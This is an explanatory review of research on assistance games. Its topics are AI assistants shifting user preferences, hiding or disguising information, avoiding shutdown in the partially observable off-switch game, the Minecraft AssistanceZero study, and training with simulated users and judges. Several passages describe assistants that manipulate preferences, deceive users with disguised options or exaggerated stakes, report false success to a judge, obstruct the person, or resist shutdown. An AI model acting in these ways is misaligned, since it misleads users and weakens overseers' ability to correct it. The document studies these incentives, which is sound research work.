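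Only the constrained and unanimous objectives give acceptable results in every column, mostly by leaving people as they are. But the examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues designed them to show that each objective can fail, not to measure how often it does. They also judged for themselves which results were acceptable, and they invite readers to disagree.

Carroll and colleagues compare the problem to combining the wishes of different people, where no method satisfies every reasonable requirement. Since people still manage to vote and to help friends whose wishes change, they hope that assistants can make acceptable compromises without a perfect rule. However, an assistant that serves one person over time can influence what that person later wants, while someone counting votes can't usually change the voters.

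### Influence that people want

Not all influence is bad, so the constrained objective may not be a reasonable default. Tutors and therapists are supposed to change people, and some AI systems do the same jobs.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can leave her there, which she rates at 10, or nudge her to work out, which she rates at −100. After exercising, she rates the nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The mathematics is identical to Bob's, but many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, or at least hesitate to object.

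No rule that looks only at the rewards and transition probabilities can nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. A critic could fairly say that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, such as whether the videos are true or whether Diana once asked for encouragement. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could elicit and write down every relevant difference for a system that operates across all of a person's life.

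The unanimous objective avoids this problem when every version of the person agrees. Suppose a student rates a Spanish lesson at 2 before the course and 8 after it, and rates having no lesson at 0 both times. The lesson passes the test, even though it changes what the student enjoys. If the student is mildly bored by Spanish at first and rates the lesson at −1, it fails, no matter how grateful the student would be a year later. Much of education would fail in the same way, and so would Diana's nudge.

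Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that alignment should govern how AI systems shape preferences over time. They point out that institutions already shape preferences openly. Aristotle thought moral education should train people's desires through habit, and public health programmes try to change people's wish to smoke. Bioethicists distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those that result from coercion or illness.

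Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, and based on good information, with limits on manipulation. These criteria would help with the easy cases: Bob's videos fail the test of good information, and Diana's exercise passes it. But the requirement of endorsement on reflection again raises the question of which version of the person is reflecting, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion.

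### What uncertainty about θ does not settle

Unlike the systems in these examples, a Bayesian assistant doesn't know θ. Whether this uncertainty makes it careful about changing people depends on which θ its return refers to.

The proof that an assistant can't expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction assumed that its actions don't change θ. If θ′ is what the user will want after action a, and f is the feedback that follows, the same steps give:

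Σ_f P(f | a) × P(θ′ | f, a) = P(θ′ | a)

The assistant still can't expect to fool itself, because its average belief after the feedback equals what it predicted before. But that prediction now depends on its action, a. The assistant can make the user more likely to want A, and its belief that the user wants A will then rise because the user really is more likely to want it.

Suppose the kitchen assistant thinks users are equally likely to want plan A or plan B, and that the photographs would convert 60% of those who want B. Users answer truthfully when asked. If the assistant asks straight away, it builds the right kitchen and expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. If it shows the photographs first, 80% of users will say A. When the plans are scored by what users want at the end, the assistant expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. When they are scored by what users wanted at the start, it expects 0.8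 × 0.625 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.2, because only 62.5% of the users who say A originally wanted it.

| Standard for the return | Ask, then build | Show photographs, ask, then build |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants at the end | 8 | 9.2 |
| What the user wanted at the start | 8 | 6.2 |

In both rows, the assistant has an accurate model of the human and updates correctly on the same evidence. The rows differ only in the standard, which the designer has to set before any Bayesian updating can begin.

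In the earlier section's terms, "what the user wants at the end" is a riggable target. The assistant can discover but not change "what the user wanted at the start," so a designer who only wants to prevent rigging will choose the starting preferences. That choice protects the kitchen user, but it makes Derek a poet and leaves him miserable.

More knowledge would not remove the choice either. Carroll and colleagues gave their systems complete knowledge of every θ and of how each one arises, and the eight objectives still conflicted. Adding θ to the state and using a single reward function that depends on it doesn't help, because that function either scores each step by the person's current θ, which is the real-time objective, or leaves the choice open. They also prove that an ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward can represent any objective a designer chooses, if the state records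 the full history. The fixed reward in an assistance game can therefore express any of the eight objectives, but someone has to choose which one.

The assistant can't settle which of Bob's preferences should count just by treating the choice as another unknown and asking him. He will choose his original preferences if it asks before the videos and his new ones if it asks afterwards. To interpret either answer, the assistant needs an assumption about whether to trust the earlier or the later Bob. This is another of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour.

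A more promising idea is to let θ include preferences about being changed. Bob might object to videos converting him but be happy to change his mind after reading a good history book. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that reward functions can score the change from one θ to another. An assistant that gave weight to such preferences would have a reason not to show the photographs. This approach would work as long as the user's views on being changed stayed the same while their other views changed.

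### How much do systems shift preferences in practice?

Language models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate those users (see "Does ordinary training on human ratings already treat them as evidence?"). The experiments measured the models' behavior but not changes in what the users wanted, which are harder to measure because nobody can observe wants directly.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, avoided this problem by simulating the users as well. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and all of them start near 130°. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a selection, the user picks something, and the user's taste moves towards whatever they expect to find satisfying. Users whose tastes lie in either of two regions of the circle choose more predictably, so a recommender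 can get more engagement from them.

The researchers scored users' choices against three sets of tastes: their tastes at the time, their tastes at the start, and the "natural" tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Tastes at the start | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
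| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got 31% more engagement than the one that didn't, and it drove users into one small region of the circle. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value by the standards they started with. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly, which fits the clickbait example.

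The penalty worked, but engagement fell by about 30%. This is less impressive than it looks, since the researchers trained the penalized system to maximize the sum of the three columns. They also chose a setting in which a system that planned ahead could gain from manipulation, so the experiment shows what happens when that incentive exists. They warn that not every real setting will have it.

The more practical contribution is a way to check a recommender before releasing it. The researchers trained a network on 7,500 recorded histories of what simulated users saw and picked, without access to their tastes, and used it to predict how tastes would shift under a new recommender. The network overrated the harmful system, predicting a total of 8.91 across the three measures when the true total was 6.33, but it correctly predicted that the penalized system would score much higher. A penalized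 system trained only on the network's predictions scored 15.52, close to the 16.05 it scored when trained on the simulated users. The method still needs someone to specify a model of how people's tastes lead to their choices.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice. There is much more evidence that preferences are easy to change, and Kanwal and Tran review decades of it. After choosing between two options, people tend to like the one they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially if they had no strong preference to begin with. They favour a medical treatment when they are told its survival rate but not when they are told the equivalent death rate. Their apparent preferences also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. In one experiment, simple automated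 agents that encouraged cooperation between particular pairs of people increased cooperation across the whole network.

Most of this research is about people in general rather than AI assistants, but it applies to the kitchen assistant's simplest question. If the assistant shows plan A to a user with no firm view, the user's thumbs-up may be part of why they like it. Asking is therefore a form of influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, even without flattery. Asking also makes the influence hard to measure, since a developer who surveys users before and after they use an assistant may change their preferences with the first survey.

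## Can a helpful assistant gain by hiding information?

An assistant decides what its user sees whenever it asks a question or reports on its work. The standard assistance game leaves this out, because both players see the whole state of the world. Real users see only a log, a summary or a shortlist. Emmons and colleagues found that an assistant that shares the user's goal exactly can sometimes do best by withholding information, even when the user is perfectly rational.

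### A game in which nobody sees everything

Their partially observable assistance game keeps the states, actions, reward parameters and shared reward function of the ordinary game. It adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule for who sees what:

O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ)

This is the probability that the person observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴿ, given the new state and what both players just did. As before, only the person knows θ. Each player's policy can now depend only on what that player has seen and done.

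An assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have changed the world in the same way and earned the same immediate reward, but given the person a strictly more informative observation. "More informative" has Blackwell's meaning, so someone with the more informative observation could have produced the other one from it. Requiring the same effects and reward excludes cases in which showing more has a drawback, such as a delay.

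By this definition, an assistant interferes whenever it summarizes a document that it could have passed on in full without any downside. It also interferes if it hides a fact that the user already knows. So interference in this sense is not necessarily harmful.

### When it pays to reveal errors

Suppose an assistant is installing CUDA, the graphics-card toolkit, on a remote machine where logging is off. It can install straight away or turn logging on first, and the installation works half the time either way. The user then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't, and not running it is worth 0.

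With logging on, the user runs the experiment only after a success, so the average payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. With logging off, running the experiment would have an average payoff of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the user skips it and gets 0. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, although half the time this reveals its own failure. A system trained by RLHF could learn to hide the same failure, because its score depends on how the log looks to a rater ("Does ordinary training on human ratings already treat them as evidence?").

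Emmons and colleagues prove that when an assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes with what the person sees and the person takes it at face value. Having no private information means that anything the assistant observes can be worked out from what the person observes.

The proof starts with any optimal pair of policies in which the assistant sometimes hides something, and changes the assistant's policy so that it shows this information instead. The person can mentally degrade the fuller observation exactly as the assistant would have, then act as before. The total reward is the same, so the pair without hiding is also optimal. This works only if the person knows when and how the assistant would have hidden something, so the proof requires that the assistant have no private information.

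### Hiding the versions that will not work

In their next example, a user asks for a list of the available CUDA versions. Of ten versions, some are available, and only some of those are compatible with the user's other software. The user can see which are available, and the assistant can see which are compatible. The assistant can act only by removing versions from the list. The user then installs a version, which is worth 1 if it is both available and compatible.

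Suppose four versions are available and only one is compatible. A user who sees the full list has a 25% chance of choosing the right one. If the assistant removes the three that won't work, the chance is 100%. Removing them counts as interference, since the full list is more informative about what is available, yet every optimal pair of policies in this game involves this interference. The earlier proof doesn't apply, because a user who doesn't know which versions are compatible can't filter the full list themselves.

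The user doesn't need to know that the assistant has filtered the list. Even if they assume it is complete, they can pick anything on it and get the best result.

The incentive disappears if the assistant can tell the human which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it privately knows, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which it never takes an interfering action. If both players share everything they know, planning also gets easier, because the game becomes a POMDP.

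### Why free evidence still does not hurt

This is consistent with Good's theorem that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence ("Why would an assistant that treats approval as evidence not seek approval?"), because the theorem is about a lone decision-maker, whose evidence isn't selected by someone else. In the CUDA example, the user learns about compatibility from which versions the assistant leaves out. If the assistant always showed the full list, the user would learn more about availability and nothing about compatibility.

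Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, another rule would have affected the world and the immediate reward in the same way but told the person more, taking into account how the rule depends on what the assistant knows. The filtering policy doesn't interfere in this sense, because neither the full list nor the filtered one can be recovered from the other.

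Under this definition, they prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere. Among the assistant's optimal policies, they choose the one that leaves the person least uncertain about the world. If that policy interfered, there would be a more informative policy with the same effects. The more informative policy would also be optimal, because the person could privately degrade its signal to match the original. But it would leave the person less uncertain, which contradicts the choice.

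An assistant following such a policy may still take interfering actions all the time. Suppose a broken thermometer shows a random number below zero when it's cold and a random number above zero when it's warm. An assistant with better information about the weather could overwrite each reading with its own estimate. Each overwrite destroys a signal, but a person who knows what the assistant is doing ends up better informed about the temperature.

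### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

An assistant may also hide information to find out what the user wants. In one example, a user picks one of two machines in a computing cluster. Each machine is built around either graphics cards or ordinary processors, and the processors are made by AMD or Intel. The user cares a lot about graphics cards versus processors and a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a graphics machine and a processor machine for the user. The right choice now is worth 1, and the right choice later is worth 10.

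Sometimes both machines on offer are processor machines. The user then picks their preferred brand, and the assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters later. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, the user's choice reveals which type they want. If the assistant initially thought both preferences equally likely, the disguise raises the expected value of the later job from 5 to 10 and lowers the value of the current one by at most 1.

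This case is harder to defend than the filtered list because the user sees a machine that doesn't exist, while every version on the filtered list was available. The disguise also counts as interference under both definitions.

An optimal pair without the disguise exists, but it requires the user to follow a code agreed on beforehand. When both machines have processors, a user who wants graphics cards could always pick the first machine and one who doesn't could always pick the second, regardless of which machine they prefer. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They prove that in games like this one, every optimal pair has either a user who gives up some immediate reward to signal or an assistant that interferes.

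Letting the assistant send messages to the user doesn't change this, because the missing information is on the user's side. If both can send each other everything they privately know, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the user picks their favourite option and the assistant hides nothing. This condition is hard to meet because people can't write down everything they want.

The assistant could still ask the user one question about graphics cards. Emmons and colleagues reply that they have in mind an assistant with many decisions to make, for which asking every time would be cumbersome. This is a fair reason to ask rarely, but a weak reason to use disguise. In the example, one question would settle the matter without affecting the current job, so the disguise is better only if the question bothers the user more than getting the wrong machine would.

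### Sparing someone who makes mistakes

The remaining reason applies even when neither player has private information. It depends on the noisy-rational model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake ("What if the assistant's model of the person is wrong?").

A user has to choose between two flags for a terminal command. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives both values exactly, or a short summary, which says which flag is better but not by how much. A user with only the summary expects the better flag to be worth 4. With β = 1, the results are:

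| What the user reads | Apparent gap between the flags | Chance of picking the better flag | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Short summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The two kinds of manual average 3.86, so the summary is slightly better. It does slightly worse when the difference is large, because the user is less careful than they would have been, but it gains more when the difference is small.

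Perhaps surprisingly, the assistant gains by hiding information only when the user is rational enough. The summary is better than the manual only when β is above about 0.77. At β = 0.5, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52. At β = 2, the summary is ahead, at 4.00 against 3.94, and both approach 4 as β grows further. The manual helps a very noisy user get the high-stakes choice right more often, which matters most for that user. A more rational user already gets that choice right, so the only mistakes left to prevent are careless ones when little is at stake.

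Emmons and colleagues prove that for every level of noise there is a game in which the best assistant must interfere, by both definitions. The incentive disappears only if the user is perfectly rational. A communication channel wouldn't help, because the assistant isn't hiding private information, and the extra detail itself makes the user careless.

They describe the manual as long and therefore easy to misread, which is a sensible reason to prefer a summary, but its length doesn't enter the calculation. The gain is under 2% and comes entirely from the assumption that people choose badly when they know little is at stake. This is decent evidence that withholding detail can help in principle, but only weak evidence that it would help with real manuals. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) addresses fallible users more directly. Its assistant treats what the user can reliably evaluate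 as another hidden quantity to infer, and plans its proposals accordingly.

### The product game

To measure the trade-off, Emmons and colleagues built a small game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The user sees the first quality of every product. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide up to four products. The user then picks from the rest, favouring products with high visible quality, and β sets how noisy that choice is. The assistant's best method is to hide the products with the lowest second quality, treating unseen qualities as 0.5.

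The researchers simulated 30,000 games for each setting. When the user was almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for the user, even though it knew less than the user. As the user became more rational, hiding too many products wasted what the user knew. When the assistant had no private information, each additional hidden product lowered the result. As the assistant's private information increased, so did the best number of products to hide, up to a point.

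The game is simple enough to calculate exact averages for the extreme cases, a user who picks at random and one who always picks the product that looks best:

| Products hidden | Random user, assistant knows 2 | Best-looking, assistant knows 0 | Best-looking, assistant knows 2 | Best-looking, assistant knows 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
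| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Hiding is a crude way to pass on knowledge. If the assistant knew all five second qualities and could tell them to a rational user, the average would be about 1.48, higher than any amount of hiding achieves. The experiment tests one invented game with simulated users, so it shows how the incentives change but not how large they would be for a real shopping assistant.

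### Is it manipulation?

The argument for calling this interference rather than deception assumes that the person knows the assistant's policy and so keeps calibrated beliefs. Emmons and colleagues add that the person doesn't need to know the policy exactly. It is enough to have accurate probabilities over the policies the assistant might have or, if the assistant changes between rounds, to know its starting policy and how it updates.

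In the computing cluster example, suppose the user is offered one machine of each kind half the time and two processor machines the other half, and the assistant always disguises one of the two processor machines as a graphics machine. The user then always sees what looks like one machine of each kind. A user who knows this policy correctly gives a 50% chance that the graphics machine is real, but one who doesn't know it is certain the machine is real and is wrong half the time. For the second user, the disguise is deception in the ordinary sense, even though the assistant is doing it for their benefit.

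The filtered list has a milder version of the same problem. A user who assumes the list is complete installs the right version but wrongly believes the others aren't available. This does no harm in the game, because the game ends there. Outside the game, the user might tell a colleague that the version they need doesn't exist. A line under the list saying that three incompatible versions are hidden would prevent this and take almost no effort to add.

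Under the noisy-rational model, an assistant also has a reason to exaggerate. If the user believes whatever they see, the assistant does best when every choice looks important. In the terminal example, a user who knows that the better flag is worth 1 picks it 73% of the time, but a user who wrongly believes that it is worth 7 picks it 99.9% of the time. An assistant can't create that false belief just by withholding detail from someone who knows its policy, but it can by misstating the stakes to a trusting user. This raises the shared reward, so it counts as help.

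All of these benefits assume an assistant that has the right goal and chooses optimally. An assistant that is wrong about the person can use the same methods and make its mistake harder to find. If the kitchen assistant is mistakenly sure that the user would hate plan B and leaves it out of the brochure, the user can't object, and the assistant loses the evidence that would have corrected it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that an assistant could tell users when it is interfering and let them override the interference. Their proofs don't require this, but it would help in cases the proofs don't cover.

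Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave the players in the off-switch game different information and found that even an assistant helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. More information or communication never lowers the reward the two can expect to share, but adding a limited-capacity communication channel can make an optimal assistant defer to the person less often.

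## Can assistants be trained this way, and what does the training reward?

An assistance game scores the assistant on θ, which only the person knows. A developer can't calculate that score for a real user, but can calculate it for an invented one. The training recipe is:

1. Draw a goal θ from a stock of goals.
2. Let a simulated person who knows θ act alongside an assistant that doesn't.
3. Score the assistant on how well the result meets θ, and adjust it so that whatever scored well becomes more likely.

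The simulated user can praise the assistant or complain about it, but the reaction isn't part of the score. In the two-plan example, the trainer might simulate a user who wants plan B. The assistant asks its question, the user replies, and the assistant gets 1 for carrying out B and 0 for carrying out A. Over thousands of simulated users, asking plainly averages 0.85 and flattering averages 0.50. Training therefore favours the plain question, even though flattery gets more thumbs-ups.

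Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the assistant. Let a be the question it asks, f the reply, and b(f) what it does next. The average training score is on the left of this equation, and Bayes' rule turns it into the right:

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_f P(f | θ, a) × R(b(f), θ) = Σ_f P(f | a) Σ_θ P(θ | f, a) × R(b(f), θ)

The right side is the quantity that a Bayesian assistant maximizes. So a policy with the highest possible training score does as well as a perfect Bayesian assistant whose prior is the stock of goals and whose human model is the simulated person. Mistakes in the stock of goals or the simulated person carry over to the policy. If the simulated users answer a flattering question the same way they answer a plain one, both questions earn 0.85, and training doesn't discourage flattery.

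This training method works only when the trainer knows the goal. With a real customer, the trainer has little evidence of the goal except the customer's reaction. A developer who kept training the assistant on real customers would probably have to use ratings, so the score would again depend on the rater's judgment.

### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and seven colleagues at Berkeley, reports the largest test of this approach in a true assistance game. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block, counting air, and each player has more than 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

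There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The assistant can still make good guesses because the goals are blueprints of houses that people built, which share features such as walls and roofs. It can also help in some ways while knowing almost nothing about the goal, such as by digging out the foundation once the person has marked its outline. The test houses were separate from the training houses.

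The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method. PPO easily learned to build a house it could see, but it barely learned to help with a hidden one. The researchers attribute this to a noisy learning signal. The reward depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about a hidden house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

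The best version of PPO had no memory of past steps, got an extra training signal for placing correct blocks, and earned reward only for its own actions. The results with a simulated person were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
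| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

In a footnote, the researchers warn that rewarding the assistant only for its own actions "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous". Suppose a wall needs ten blocks, and the person would place six and the assistant four. If the two share a reward for every block placed, the assistant gets 10 whoever builds the wall. If it is rewarded only for the blocks it places itself, it gets 4 by cooperating and 10 by keeping the person away from the wall. This second reward still depends on the true goal and uses no ratings, but it gives the assistant a reason to get in the person's way.

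### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can tell who is winning. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so its network has to predict both. The network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

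- The policy head suggests which actions are worth considering.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every position in the grid, the probability of each type of block in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

To choose an action, the program simulates taking one, samples a human response from the human-action head, and estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's probabilities. If the goal head gives a 70% chance that a position should hold a plank, placing one there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which falls to zero at 50%. The program repeats this many times, exploring promising branches further, and tends to choose the action it explored most.

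Training then adjusts the policy head to match the search's choices, the value head to predict the reward that followed, and the human-action head to predict what the simulated person did. The goal head learns from the true blueprint, which the trainer has. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true blueprint, and the correct Bayesian posterior has the lowest average penalty. In the two-plan example, 82% of the simulated users who approve after a plain question want plan A, so the goal head would learn to give plan A a probability of 0.82 in that situation.

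Without memory, the assistant's own building did slightly more harm than good, presumably because it couldn't combine clues from different moments. The researchers penalized the goal head for drifting from its earlier predictions, since it otherwise overfitted to the houses it had seen most recently. Removing that penalty cut the assistant's share of the building from about 25% to 18%.

### Choosing the simulated person

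All of this depends on the simulated person behaving like a real one. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and made eight human models. In half the sessions the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. Two of the models learned to build well without any human data, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three imitated the recordings. The last three combined imitation with search, so that the simulated person prefers actions that are both useful and typical of people.

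| Human model | Error in predicting people who build alone | Built alone after 10 minutes | Built alone after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, from solo sessions | 2.11 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, from helped sessions | 2.13 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, from both | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search, from solo sessions | 2.18 | 66% | 82% |
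| Imitation with search, from helped sessions | 2.25 | 74% | 92% |
| Imitation with search, from both | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The models that only maximized reward were far better at building than real people and predicted their actions badly. The pure imitation models predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated and they built too slowly. The combined models predicted actions nearly as well and built at about the speed of real people.

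The researchers then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with the others as well, to check that it hadn't just learned the quirks of its training partner. Assistants trained with the combined models did best, and those trained with the two reward-only models did worst. The PPO model approximates noisy rationality, the assumption behind much of the theory of assistance games, so this result is a practical reason for caution about that assumption.

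When paired with the human model in the second-to-last row, the final assistant built about 26% of each house and cut the model's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, a method called supervised fine-tuning, built about 3% of the house and reduced the actions only to 241, even after the researchers searched 540 combinations of training settings.

### The human study, and what it left out

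Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with a human expert, in varying orders. Nobody told them which assistant they had. They rated the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1, and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

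Participants especially liked how the assistant handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The researchers had not written a rule for this. A person who breaks a block gives evidence about θ, and training on the hidden house rewarded the assistant for using that evidence.

The experiment doesn't show that this training beats RLHF, because it didn't include an RLHF comparison. RLHF's raters would have had to compare single actions, more than half of which are movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. That is a reasonable reason for leaving it out. Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of the usual training for chatbots, but it comes before any ratings.

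The researchers also didn't measure deception, and the Minecraft game could hardly have tested their claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. Both players see every block, so the assistant can't hide a badly built wall.

### Hidden tasks for a chatbot

The paper ends with the proposal mentioned earlier, in which one language model plays the user and another judges the result. The chat messages are the two players' actions, and θ is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. The model playing the user knows the task and may have had extra training on real conversations. For a coding assistant, θ could instead be a set of tests the program must pass. If the user can't see some of those tests, the assistant is rewarded for fixing bugs the user would never have noticed.

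This would reward clarifying questions, since the assistant would often have to find out what the task is. The score would also no longer depend on the simulated user's opinion. But any of the three parts that replace the real person can bring back the pressure to please.

The judge is the most obvious route, because it may be able to check no more than a user could. Suppose an assistant tries to book a trip and its tool returns an error. If it reports the error, the user offers another card, and the booking then goes through half the time. If it claims success, there is no booking, but a judge who reads only the conversation believes the claim 70% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

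| | Judge checks the booking system | Judge reads only the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Report the error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Claim success | 0 | 0.7 |

A judge that reads only the conversation is in the same position as the rater with the incomplete log ("Does ordinary training on human ratings already treat them as evidence?"). The task description doesn't help, because it doesn't show what happened. Even a judge that checks the booking system discourages the lie only because honesty might still save the trip. If nothing could save the trip, both answers would score 0, and the scores would give the assistant no reason to prefer the truth.

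The simulated user's behavior affects what the assistant learns, even though its opinion of the assistant isn't part of the score. Suppose that simulated users, like many real ones, are more patient with an assistant that compliments them, and answer four questions instead of two. If each answer adds 0.1 to the score, flattery raises the score by 0.2. Training would then reward flattery, although the score measures the right thing.

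The third part is the stock of tasks, which determines what counts as success. If no task description includes wanting to hear about problems, training doesn't penalize the assistant for keeping quiet about them. If a developer built the stock from past conversations that users rated highly, it would overrepresent tasks at which earlier assistants had only seemed successful. Because each simulated user keeps one goal throughout, the recipe in effect judges the assistant by the person's initial preferences.

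### Training a language model to ask

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, created tasks whose goals the trainer knows exactly. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each one into individual details, and hid up to 15 of them. A language model then rewrote the remaining details as an ordinary request for an image.

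The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It questioned a simulated user who had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. It then wrote its own description of the picture, and a judge checked this against each hidden detail with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the car is red. The score was the share of hidden details the assistant recovered. The judge's task is much narrower than deciding whether a conversation went well, so the assistant has less room to raise its score by impressing the judge.

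On 78 descriptions not seen in training, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details when it could ask one question about each description, and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%. The trained model had therefore learned to ask better questions but not to guess better.

The model was worse at judging when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less on average. It had never chosen the number of questions in training, so its score had given it no feedback on when another question was worthwhile. Training with simulated users who might lose patience didn't help, even in tests with impatient users.

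The researchers then ran a study with 76 people, who each looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per image with the trained assistant, versus 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The final images were also slightly closer to the photographs. However, each question was about 21 words longer. The training score had limited the number of questions but did not penalize their length.

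This is good evidence that skill learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because M R and colleagues gave everyone a fixed target to copy and measured similarity to that target, not how satisfied people were. They tested the trained model only against its untrained version, so the study doesn't compare a goal-based score with ratings either.

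The recipe can also reward help that the person wouldn't ask for. In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a coach that shares the controls with people learning to race drones. A learner may be happy to let the coach do most of the flying, because the laps go better. In the simulator, the training process has access to the learner's hidden skill level, and the coach earns reward only when that skill rises, so it has an incentive to step back and let the learner fail sometimes.

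In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. The researchers class this as a non-cooperative game because the learner and the coach have different rewards. The designers chose independent skill as the goal, which they could not have determined through simulation.

### When the simulated user gives the marks

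A simulated user can also supply the score. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Google researchers Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate people who use chatbots. Before each message, the simulated user writes a private reaction to the assistant's last answer, including a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers used these ratings as the reward for training assistants. This matched the results of training with a separate judge and took less than half the computation.

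This is the feedback maximizer again, with a simulated rater in place of a human one. The simulated user's private reasoning considers only what a real user could observe, such as formatting or whether the assistant followed every instruction. That makes the simulation more realistic, but a confident wrong date for the bridge will look fine to the simulated user. Developers have a practical reason to choose this arrangement over one that checks the result, because it takes less computation.

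The ratings are also only a rough estimate of people's real opinions. Naous and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, infer people's private reactions from 135,901 recorded conversations, because the people had not written their reactions down. On conversations set aside for testing, the largest simulator's ratings had a correlation of about 0.45 with the reference ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

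Other researchers have worked on making simulated users behave more like people. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), ordinary chatbots are poor at playing users, and assistants perform worse with simulators trained on real users' messages than with chatbots playing users. An assistant that looks helpful with an easy simulated user may therefore disappoint real ones. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues reward a simulator when a language-model judge can't tell its messages from a real person's.

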